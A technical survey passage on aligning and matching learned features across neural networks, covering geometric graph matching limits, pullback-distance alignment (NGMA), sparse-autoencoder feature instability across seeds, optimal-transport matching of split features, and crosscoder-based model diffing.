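Edges in the random models are independent of each other, but distances between features or inputs are not. If two points are both close to a third, they must be close to each other, so many edges in a graph built from these distances repeat the same information.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, drew $n$ random points in a space with few dimensions, $d$, moved each coordinate by a random error of typical size $\sigma$, and asked when the distances between points still determine the matching. Matching nearly all the points requires $\sigma$ to be much smaller than $n^{-1/d}$, which is roughly the spacing between neighbouring points. Matching every point requires $\sigma$ to be much smaller than $n^{-2/d}$. For 16,384 points in a plane, these limits are 0.008 and 0.00006.

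With an error of 0.1, the squared distances before and after the move still have a correlation of 0.99. Yet each point near the centre of the cloud has about 80 others within 0.1 of it, so the matching is hopeless. If the weights were independent, a correlation of 0.049 would be enough for a perfect match. A high correlation between two models' distances therefore doesn't guarantee that individual nodes can be matched, particularly if the nodes lie on a surface with few dimensions.

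Geometric structure makes matching much less difficult when the points have many dimensions. Huang and colleagues recorded only whether the similarity of each pair of points exceeded a threshold. They found a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers the whole matching at any fixed positive correlation between corresponding points, provided the number of dimensions is at least a sufficiently large power of $\ln n$. Feature directions in a residual stream with 768 dimensions could be closer to this case, unless most of them occupy a small part of the space.

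All these models also assume that the errors at different edges or points are independent and that every node has a partner. Two trained networks can violate both assumptions. The rest of this section is about errors that follow a pattern.

### Why ordinary distances disagree

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) studied distortion in variational autoencoders. In these models, an encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, and a decoder reconstructs the image from those numbers. Two models need not space the same images in the same way, so one may use a large region of its latent space for a small visual difference that the other fits into a small region.

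For example, suppose three images P, Q and R are single grey pixels with brightness 0, 2 and 3. Model A represents each image by its brightness $x$, and model B represents it by $2^x$.

| | P | Q | R | Distance P–Q | Distance Q–R | Distance P–R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, and model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The sum of products for the correct matching is 2·3 + 1·4 + 3·7 = 31. Reversing the order, so that P in model A is matched with R in model B, gives 2·4 + 1·3 + 3·7 = 32. No matching scores higher, and rescaling either model's distances doesn't change which matching scores highest. A perfect solver therefore returns the reversed matching, even though both models represent every image without loss or noise.

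The pullback distance avoids this by measuring how much the decoded image changes along the path between two latent points. In model B, the decoder turns a latent value $w$ back into the brightness $\log_2 w$. Going from 1 to 4 changes the brightness by 2, and going from 4 to 8 changes it by 1. These are the same distances as in model A.

With more dimensions, the calculation starts with small steps. If $J(z)$ is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at the latent point $z$, a small step $u$ changes the decoded image by $J(z)u$. The squared length of that change is

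$$u^\top G(z)\,u, \qquad G(z) = J(z)^\top J(z)$$

The pullback distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them, where a path's length is the sum of the lengths of its steps. It equals the distance between the corresponding images along the surface formed by all possible images of that kind. Syrota and colleagues prove that two models give the same distance, whatever their architecture or training objective, if each maps every image on the surface to its own latent point and the mapping is smooth in both directions.

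Finding the shortest path for millions of pairs would take too long, so they measure along the straight line between the latent points instead. In their tests, the lengths measured this way were typically 12–16% longer than the shortest paths but ranked the pairs almost identically. They also train eight decoders for each model and average the results. The decoders disagree in regions without data, which makes paths through those regions longer.

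### Neural Gromov-Monge Alignment

Syrota and colleagues' method, Neural Gromov-Monge Alignment (NGMA), uses these distances to fit a map between two models without known pairs:

1. Compute the pullback distances between all the points in each model's sample.
2. For every point, list how its distances to the other points are distributed, and match points with similar lists. This is a linear problem, so the solver can't get stuck in a local optimum.
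3. Use the result as the starting point for Gromov-Wasserstein matching, and shift the weight from the linear score to the Gromov-Wasserstein mismatch in stages.
4. Train one neural network to map model A's space to model B's and another to map it back. The training objective rewards them for following the matching, preserving pullback lengths and undoing each other.
5. Keep the pairs of points on which both maps agree, and refit the maps to them.

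The networks in step 4 can bend the space, unlike the rotation that GeoWarP fits. This flexibility is necessary because pullback distances can agree even when one latent space is a bent version of the other.

The main test used images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (FashionMNIST). All models for a dataset were trained on the same images but differed in their prior, the distribution that training pushes the latent points towards. Some had a Gaussian prior and others a VampPrior, a more flexible mixture that the model learns. The maps were fitted to 3,000 images in each model, and the two sets had no images in common. The table shows how strongly the two models' distances correlate under the correct pairing, and how often each map ranked the correct partner first among 10,000 new images. The last column shows the results for a rotation fitted to 3,000 correct pairs.

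| Dataset and priors | Ordinary distances | Pullback distances | NGMA | GeoWarP | Rotation from correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, both Gaussian | 0.90–0.94 | 0.99 | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| Digits, both VampPrior | 0.96–0.97 | 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.930 | 0.936 |
| Digits, different priors | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.512 |
| Clothes, both Gaussian | 0.91–0.93 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.782 |
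| Clothes, both VampPrior | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.979 | 0.656 | 0.747 |
| Clothes, different priors | 0.61 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.871 | 0.065 | 0.071 |

The last row is the clearest case of distortion. Apart from NGMA, GeoWarP was the best method that used no pairs or labels, and it found the correct partner for only 6.5% of the images. Even a rotation fitted to the correct pairs reached only 7.1%, so a better search would have improved GeoWarP's result very little.

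NGMA's advantage depends on pullback distances as well as its flexible map. When Syrota and colleagues replaced pullback distances with ordinary ones throughout, NGMA's result for clothes with different priors fell from 0.871 to 0.051. For digits with Gaussian priors, it fell only from 0.967 to 0.949, so pullback distances matter most when the two models shape their spaces differently.

Another test shows why a correlation threshold for random errors can't be applied to distortion. Both samples contained the same images, so a perfect matching existed. If the errors were independent, a correlation of 0.10 would be enough to recover it for 3,000 nodes. The ordinary distances of models with different priors correlate at 0.71 for digits and 0.61 for clothes, but matching on them led to maps that retrieved only 35% and 68% of the partners. The solver may explain part of this shortfall, though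 it reached at least 99% with pullback distances.

Syrota and colleagues also aligned pairs of models of gene activity in lung cells. The two models in a pair were trained on different cells, up to 19,600 each. NGMA found the correct partner for 38% of 10,000 new cells, compared with 13% for GeoWarP and 62% for a flexible map fitted to correct pairs. NGMA matched about nine in ten cells to a cell of the right type. Pullback distances can therefore work beyond images and without shared training data, although the matching lost much of the detail about individual cells.

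### Why symmetry makes the match ambiguous

Agreement on distances isn't enough to identify the correct map if the data have a symmetry, which is a way of moving the points around that preserves every distance and leaves each region as densely populated as before. Applying the symmetry and then the correct map gives another map that fits equally well. Syrota and colleagues prove that, without pairs, the correct map is the only perfect fit exactly when the data have no symmetry except leaving every point in place.

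One example uses points on a sphere, with the second model's points lying on the same sphere rotated by 60 degrees. If the points are spread evenly, any rotation fits. If they concentrate around one spot, that spot can be matched, but the sphere can still be turned around it or reflected. Three suitably placed clusters leave only the correct rotation. With 2,000 independently drawn points in each model, matching the lists of distances recovered the rotation to within 5 degrees for three clusters. For the even spread and the single cluster, the error stayed large however many points the solver used.

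The solver can miss the correct match even when it is unique. For three clusters of different sizes, 4–8 of 10 runs ended more than 90 degrees off when the solver tackled the Gromov-Wasserstein problem directly. Starting from the lists of distances prevented these failures when the solver used at least eight points per side. The lists alone can be ambiguous, because two points can have the same distribution of distances even when no symmetry swaps them.

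When both models contained exactly the same points in a different order, the solver recovered the rotation perfectly, even when the points were drawn from a uniform distribution. A random sample always has irregular gaps, and here both models share the same ones. Matching the units or features of two networks would resemble this easier case if every node had a partner and the distances agreed closely.

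Exact symmetries are rare because an arbitrarily small change in the frequency of different inputs can break one. However, some training methods make representations more symmetric by pushing them towards an even spread on a sphere or towards a Gaussian distribution. Syrota and colleagues point out that this can give two models the same ordinary distances while removing the information needed to find the rotation between them.

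### Faces and their mirror images

Near-symmetries are the more common problem. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, flipping every photograph left to right preserves the distances between them, and a face is about as common as its mirror image. Syrota and colleagues aligned seven pairs of models five times each, and 28 of the 35 runs succeeded. In the seven failures, the map sent faces to their mirror images, ranking the flipped photograph first for 91–99% of faces and the correct one first for at most 11%. This happened even though the models represented the two versions differently.

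A rotation fitted to correct pairs found the right partner for 99% of the faces, so distortion can't explain these failures. The matching score doesn't reliably separate failed runs from successful ones. With the Gromov-Wasserstein objective alone, the mismatch was 0.0103–0.0108 in failed runs and 0.0104–0.0106 in successful ones, so choosing the run with the lowest mismatch could select a mirrored map.

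Repeating the search from different starting points can at least expose the ambiguity. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026) describe in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* how the problem's local optima reflect its symmetries, so several very different matchings with nearly equal scores suggest that the match is ambiguous. Choosing between them requires information other than the distances. For the faces, a single known pair could be enough in principle, if that face differs clearly from its mirror image.

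### What language models and feature graphs would require

NGMA has so far aligned only small generative models with equal numbers of latent dimensions (16 for digits and clothes, 32 for faces and 20 for cells). The proofs guarantee that the best possible solution is correct, but not that the solver will find it. They also don't cover the straight-line distances or the averaging over eight decoders.

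A language model has no decoder that reconstructs its input, so the method would need to measure change in another output, and the next-token probabilities are an obvious candidate. Syrota and colleagues faced a similar problem with gene counts and used the Fisher metric, which measures how distinguishable two probability distributions are. Under this metric, raising a token's probability from 1% to 2% is about four times as large a change as raising it from 50% to 51%. Two models with the same vocabulary could be compared directly this way.

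Next-token probabilities may leave out too much, however. Two passages can lead to the same prediction for the next word while the model stores different information for later words. The distance between them would then be zero, which violates the assumption that different inputs remain distinct. Predicting longer continuations would separate more passages but take more computation. It is also unclear whether the activations for all kinds of text form one smooth, connected surface, as the theory requires. And language models often differ in width, so the map would have to connect spaces of different dimensions.

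Pullback distances take a lot of computation even for small models. Computing them for 15,000 face images took about 810 GPU-hours per model. For a language model, 3,000 positions in a text form 4.5 million pairs, and taking 32 steps along the line between each pair would require about 144 million runs through the later layers. Houry and colleagues' solver can match hundreds of thousands of points in minutes, so computing the distances would probably be the slowest step. Their solver also works only for a certain class of distances, and pullback distances may not belong to it.

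NGMA matches inputs, so applying the idea to a graph of features requires a further change. Its map could translate a feature direction, but a map that bends the space turns the same direction by different amounts at different points. A more direct approach would use the pullback metric $G$, computed from the layers that follow, to define the edges. The edge between two features with directions $d_j$ and $d_k$ would have the value $d_j^\top G(x)\,d_k$, averaged over inputs $x$. This measures how similarly small changes along the two directions affect the output, much like the causal similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues defined.

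The rescaling that distorts ordinary angles doesn't change the value of such an edge. In the earlier example, doubling one unit's activations and halving its outgoing weights changed two perpendicular directions into (2, 1) and (2, −1). If the output originally depended equally on both units, the halved weights multiply the first unit's term in the product by 1/4, so the edge value is 2·2/4 − 1·1 = 0, as it was before the rescaling.

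Near-symmetries could still mislead a matcher that uses these edges. Suppose the features for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. Shifting every day by one preserves all the distances among them, so only edges to other features can identify Monday. A "weekend" feature connected to Saturday and Sunday would rule out every shift, but not the reflection that swaps those two days. An edge from "church" to Sunday would rule out the reflection too, if both networks have learned the "church" feature and connect it in the same way.

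## Features that have no single partner in the other network

One network may have a "church" feature while the other has no corresponding feature, or has separate features for church buildings, services and clergy. If nothing corresponds, a matcher should leave the feature unmatched, as it would a point that is occluded in one of two photographs. If the feature is split across several others, leaving it unmatched is wrong.

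### Absent features and spread features

Suppose two networks read the same 60 short texts, of which 10 are about chess, 10 are about the weather and 40 each contain a number. Dictionary A has a "chess" feature and a "number" feature. Dictionary B has a "weather" feature and four number features, one each for numbers with one digit, two digits, three digits, and four or more digits. Each of these four features is active on 10 texts. Every activation is 0 or 1.

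"Number" has an activation similarity of $10/\sqrt{40\cdot 10} = 0.5$ with each of the four digit features, and "chess" has a similarity of 0 with every feature in B. A matcher that only accepts similarities of at least 0.7 leaves both unmatched. That is right for "chess" but wrong for "number", because the activations of the four digit features add up to exactly those of "number". Anyone relying on the matching would conclude that network B has no representation of numbers. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 doesn't help, because one-to-one matching would then pair "number" with one digit feature and treat the other three as new.

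A researcher can tell the two cases apart by trying to predict each feature's activation from all the features in the other dictionary. The prediction is perfect for "number" and fails for "chess". Network B may still represent "chess" even if its dictionary has no feature for it, and a researcher can check this by training a probe on the network's raw activations.

### Two dictionaries of the same network

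When two SAEs are trained on the same network, any feature in one that has no partner in the other is due to the SAEs, not to a difference between networks.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, with the training data in the same order. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on a feed-forward layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

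Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description correctly predicted 87% of the time whether a passage would activate it. Its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses real patterns that another one finds.

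The team that trained the public Gemma 2 SAEs told Paulo and Belrose that all of these SAEs started from the same seed. This probably explains part of why Balagansky and colleagues succeeded in matching them across layers.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, to measure how often each feature reappears. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The mean rate was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

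The rate of 75% is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the two are hard to compare. Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to agree, and they used a different model, a different kind of layer and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

The one-to-one rule isn't why features lack partners here. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced best-match pairing with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical. Few features lose a good partner because it is assigned to another feature, so a better assignment algorithm would improve the matching very little.

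The unstable features affect the network less. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, and this still degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them and 11% of stable ones. These results fit the earlier finding that the weakest features account for a disproportionate part of the mismatch between dictionaries.

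### Reproducible subspaces

A feature can lack a single partner even when both dictionaries cover the same part of the activation space. Suppose that dictionary A has three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every direction is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.5, so no pair passes a threshold of 0.7. But each direction is the sum of the two nearest directions in the other dictionary. For example, A's direction at 0 degrees is the sum of B's directions at 60 and 300 degrees. Both dictionaries can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two features.

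Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and the other 80 pointed in general directions. SAEs with different seeds found nearly all of the 80 every time, while the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25.

The evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. The unstable directions occupied less of the space, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the maximum, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main subspace of one seed's unstable features also described another seed's unstable features accurately. However, a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction, so some agreement is unavoidable. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one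 dictionary worked almost as well on another, which is better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Reconstruction improves before features become reproducible

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same encoder and decoder test as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the results for a layer of Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of tokens.

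| Training activations | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Both cosines are also at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million and very close at 25 million, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has converged on reproducible features. The first column also needs some caution, because the SAEs probably shared a starting point, which makes it easier for both matchings to agree. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, the partners have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with different seeds.

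Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features. One condition is that training comes close to the best possible dictionary. Another, called identifiability, is that this best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features. The plane with three directions doesn't meet this second condition if inputs occur equally often in every direction, because rotating the dictionary doesn't change its reconstruction error, no matter how much data is used.

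### Partial, soft and unbalanced matching

Partial matching uses a threshold or dummy nodes to leave some features unmatched, as image matchers do for hidden points. It handles features that are absent from the other network, but not features that are spread across several partners there. Optimal transport can divide a feature among several partners by moving mass between features, as Singh and Jaggi did between neurons. A standard cost for moving one unit of mass between features $j$ and $k$ is $c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk})$, where $\rho_{jk}$ is their activation similarity. In the example with numbers, moving "number" to a digit feature has a cost of 1 per unit of mass, and moving "chess" to any feature has a cost of 2.

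Soft matching gives every feature in a dictionary the same mass, so "chess" and "number" have 1/2 each, and the five features of dictionary B have 1/5 each. The four digit features must receive 4/5 in total, but "number" can supply only 1/2. The remaining 3/10 must come from "chess", which therefore sends 60% of its mass to features for numbers. The result depends on how finely each dictionary divides its features.

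Weighting features by their energy, or mean squared activation, fixes this. "Number" is active on 40 texts and "chess" on 10, so they get masses of 0.8 and 0.2. Each of B's features gets 0.2. "Number" now sends a quarter of its mass to each digit feature. The mass of "chess" must still go somewhere, so it goes to "weather" at the maximum cost.

Unbalanced transport removes this last requirement by allowing mass to be left unmatched for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.75 per unit on each side, leaving a unit of "chess" and a unit of "weather" unmatched adds 1.5 to the objective, less than the 2 added by pairing them. Matching "number" to its parts adds only 1, so that match is kept.

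| Method | What happens to "number" | What happens to "chess" |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Gets one of its four parts | Gets an unrelated partner |
| One-to-one matching, similarity of at least 0.7 | Stays unmatched | Stays unmatched |
| Transport with equal masses | Goes to its parts | 60% goes to features for numbers |
| Transport with energy weights | A quarter goes to each part | Goes to "weather" at the maximum cost |
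| Unbalanced transport with energy weights | A quarter goes to each part | Stays unmatched |

A single penalty for dummy nodes can't suit every feature. If a feature splits into $n$ equal parts in the other network, its similarity to each part is $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the matching cost is $2 - 2/\sqrt{n}$. With 25 parts, the cost is 1.6 and the matcher treats the feature as absent, even though the parts still add up to it exactly. Predicting the feature from all the other network's features together can reveal this relationship, which pairwise costs miss.

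Splitting also changes the edges that graph matching relies on. If another feature in A is active on the same 40 texts as "number", the edge between them has a co-activation of 1. In B, that feature's counterpart has four edges of 0.5, one to each part of "number". If the parts all point in the same direction as the original feature, the angles stay the same, so angles may be safer to use as edges when one dictionary is much finer than the other.

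### The energy-weighted transport plan

Suvorikova and colleagues developed energy-weighted transport into a general method for comparing dictionaries. If $a_j$ and $b_k$ are the shares of energy in the two dictionaries, they look for the plan $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk} + \varepsilon\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\ln\frac{P_{jk}}{a_j b_k}$$

where row $j$ of the plan adds up to $a_j$ and column $k$ adds up to $b_k$. The second term spreads the mass slightly over more pairs, which makes the solution unique and quick to compute. A standard solver finds it by rescaling rows and columns in turn, much as graduated assignment does. The fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ then states how much of feature $j$ goes to feature $k$.

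The earlier feature splits into two parts that have 64% and 36% of its energy and similarities to it of 0.8 and 0.6. If the matching includes only these three features, the plan sends 64% of the mass to the first part and 36% to the second. The costs per unit are 0.4 and 0.8, so the mean cost is 0.64 · 0.4 + 0.36 · 0.8 = 0.544. The fractions describe the split correctly, but the cost isn't zero even though the two parts together reproduce the feature exactly. A high total cost can therefore mean that two dictionaries divide the same information differently, even if neither is missing any of it.

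In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose 100 words in a text begin with L, and 20 of them are "lion". Dictionary A has one feature active on all 100 words and another active only on "lion", both with activation 1. In dictionary B, the general feature is inactive on "lion", and the "lion" feature represents both properties there. If the two original directions are perpendicular, the combined feature needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so its energy is 20 · 2 = 40. With a very small $\varepsilon$, the best plan is as follows.

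| | B: begins with L, except "lion" | B: "lion" and begins with L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: begins with L | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| A: "lion" | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 120 |

In the plan, 20% of the general feature has moved, and half of the energy of B's "lion" feature comes from the general one. One-to-one matching would pair the two general features at a similarity of 0.89 and the two "lion" features at 1. Despite these high similarities, switching off B's "lion" feature would also remove the information that the word begins with L.

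Real dictionaries give similarly lopsided results. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a small language model trained on children's stories and found two features that respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first feature's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's mass. The first feature is almost entirely contained in the second, which also responds to other things.

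These fractions are less certain in a full dictionary, where thousands of features compete for the same mass. The method is also balanced, so it must match all the mass. If features about families hold 30% of the energy in one dictionary and 25% in the other, at least 5% of the total mass must go to unrelated features. A feature whose mass has a transport cost close to 2 could be absent from the other dictionary, finely split among its features, or matched to unrelated features because of such an imbalance.

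### Training one dictionary for both networks

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It's an SAE that reads the activations of two networks on the same input and produces one list of feature strengths $f_j(x)$ for both. Each feature has a separate direction in each network:

$$\hat h^A(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat h^B(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B + b^B$$

Feature 500 in network A corresponds to feature 500 in network B by construction. If $d_{500}^B$ has length zero, network B does not use the feature, and it appears to be exclusive to A.

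In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and showed that features that seem exclusive to one model are often shared by both. The original crosscoder design penalises each feature by its activation strength times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, one for each model. This penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive.

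The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty makes a feature that is weak in one model appear absent from it. Suppose a feature has strength 1, its true lengths are 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty weight is 0.4. The best length to store is the true length minus half the penalty weight, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore stores 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model.

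The second is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder represents one shared feature by different features in the two models. A shared feature with length 1 in both models has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same activations also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose directions were identical.

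To detect both problems, they measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature they could fit to the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 confirms that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both problems because it has no penalty on length and limits how many features can be active at once, which discourages using two features where one would do.

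Comparing models with different architectures is harder, because the training objective favours features that help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. Even for the 500 features most specific to Llama, the direction in Qwen made up on average 11% of the combined length of the feature's two directions. They therefore reserved some features for each model in advance and fixed those features' directions in the other model at zero.

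On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the reserved features recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did. They also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that the method wrongly assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because, in a safety audit, missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

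Real models come with no known list of exclusive features, so they tested whether a feature's effect could be transferred to the other model. They translated the feature's direction with a separately trained linear map, steered each model with its version of the direction, and had a language model rate how similar the results were. More of the reserved features than of the standard ones got the highest exclusivity score. The reserved features included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. But a feature can also score high because the map is poor. Reserving 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features also doesn't show that 5% of the features are exclusive.

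*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports no clear separation between shared and exclusive features when one model uses a mixture of experts and the other doesn't. Crosscoders for a base model and its fine-tuned version usually show three distinct groups of features. But Minder and colleagues traced the distinct groups in the original crosscoder design to its penalty, so the finding of no clear separation may be more accurate.

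*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared dictionary for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Every model has its own encoder and decoder. In half the training steps, the active features are selected using all four models, weighted equally. In the other half, they are selected using only one model, picked at random, so that the dictionary still works when only one model is available. Each decoder is also trained to reconstruct its model's activations from the other models' feature strengths.

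The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate SAEs. Its feature activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs whose features were matched afterwards. When the 128 features for a token were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four. New models can be added without changing the existing features or their descriptions.

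The training objective rewards this agreement, so it isn't independent evidence that the networks already had the same features. The objective also makes the method unsuitable for finding features that only one model has. Measures of what the features respond to and how they affect the output correlated across models at only about 0.5, so features with the same description can still have different effects. The shared dictionary also splits features. For example, it has two for "United".

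Ognev and colleagues report that three seeds gave almost the same reconstruction quality, but the SAEs trained on small amounts of data show that similar reconstruction quality doesn't imply the same features. A shared dictionary guarantees a correspondence between the networks, but another seed could give a different dictionary and a different correspondence. Crosscoders and SharedSAE also need paired inputs for training, so they can't replace graph matching where no such inputs exist.

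### Poor instruments or no unique list?

The instability may arise because a network has a definite list of features and SAEs recover only part of it. Or there may be no such list, in which case different dictionaries describe the network equally well, and some features have no partner to find.

The strongest case for a definite list of features comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, where Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list. They prove that if the features occur in enough combinations and any $2K$ of their directions are clearly independent, no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations exactly with at most $K$ features per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ features for some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold the whole list should still recover the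 most common features.

In experiments on two text embedding models, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries of equal size trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while the main axes of variation in the same data mostly had no match. Some general features that disappeared as dictionaries grew came back in the largest ones. They no longer disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features per input, so at least some feature splitting is due to the sparse autoencoder's settings.

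The GPT-2 experiments also show that stability depends on the SAE's design. Only 0.3% of features were unstable in an SAE with the older sparsity penalty, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. However, the older design explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%, so it may have gained stability by leaving out features that are hard to learn consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues found a better compromise by pooling the features of several SAEs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training the result briefly. The new dictionary was mostly stable and explained almost as much variance as a normal SAE.

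Paulo and Belrose favour the other explanation and regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not as a list of what the network actually uses. In their experiments, larger dictionaries agreed less with each other. More training doesn't remove the disagreement either, since the share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But this plateau doesn't settle the question, because it could also arise if a unique best dictionary exists and training gets stuck before reaching it.

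The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to crowded subspaces like the one in the artificial data, where features failed to reappear. The theorem requires clearly independent directions, and three directions in one plane are never independent. Most plausibly, many common features are definite enough to match one by one, while others can only be matched as a group. The share of each kind is unclear because it depends on the SAE's design, size and training.

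SAEs can't explain every missing partner, since Convergent Learning matched units without any dictionary and still found many with no close match. The right baseline for a comparison between two networks is the rate at which features reappear across dictionaries of the same network. If two dictionaries of one network share 42% of their features, a match rate of 40% between different networks is close to the best the method could show. Training several SAEs per network also indicates which features to match individually. Features that keep reappearing can be matched one-to-one or by transport. The rest can be compared as subspaces, by testing how well each network's group of features predicts the other's on new inputs.

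## Whether connections between features carry over between networks

Comparing connections helps match features only if connected features in one network have counterparts that are also connected in the other. For example, a "Paris" feature might strengthen a "France" feature in network A. If their counterparts in network B don't affect each other, comparing connections counts against the correct pairs.

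### How an attribution graph gets its edges

In an attribution graph, each edge measures the causal influence of one feature on a later one. In the simplest case, one SAE reads the residual stream at one layer and another SAE reads it at the next layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes all the edges between the two SAEs as one matrix:

$$W = EJD$$

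The columns of $D$ are the directions of the earlier SAE's features, and the rows of $E$ are the encoder weights of the later SAE. $J$ is the Jacobian of the part of the network between the two layers, a matrix of derivatives that maps a small change in the earlier activations to the resulting change in the later ones. The entry $W_{ji}$ is therefore the derivative of later feature $j$'s encoder score with respect to earlier feature $i$'s activation. The encoder score is the number the SAE computes for a feature before it selects which features are active.

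For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the earlier feature points along (1, 0). If the Jacobian turns this direction into (1, 0.5), and the later feature has encoder weights (0.2, 1.2), the edge weight is 0.2 · 1 + 1.2 · 0.5 = 0.8. Switching off the earlier feature when its activation is 3 should lower the later feature's score by about 2.4. This estimate is exact only if the network responds linearly to the change. The Jacobian also depends on the input, so each graph describes one position in one text.

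*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the same product for cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate feed-forward layers. Their features can write to several later layers, so each edge sums the products over all the layers the earlier feature writes to. The calculation holds attention, normalisation and feed-forward nonlinearities fixed, which makes the rest of the network linear. Pruning keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95% of the edge effect. Two pruned graphs can differ only because an edge falls just above the threshold in one and just below it in the other.

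### Carrying a graph over to another dictionary

Li tested how well these edges transfer between SAEs that read the same network but started from different seeds. The Jacobian is the same for both, so only the dictionaries can make the graphs differ. Suppose every feature direction in dictionary A is a weighted sum of directions in dictionary B, so that $D_A = D_B M$, and that a second matrix $N$ builds A's encoder weights from B's in the same way. Substituting these sums into the product for A's edges leaves B's graph in the middle, with $N$ on its left and $M$ on its right:

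$$W_A = N\,W_B\,M$$

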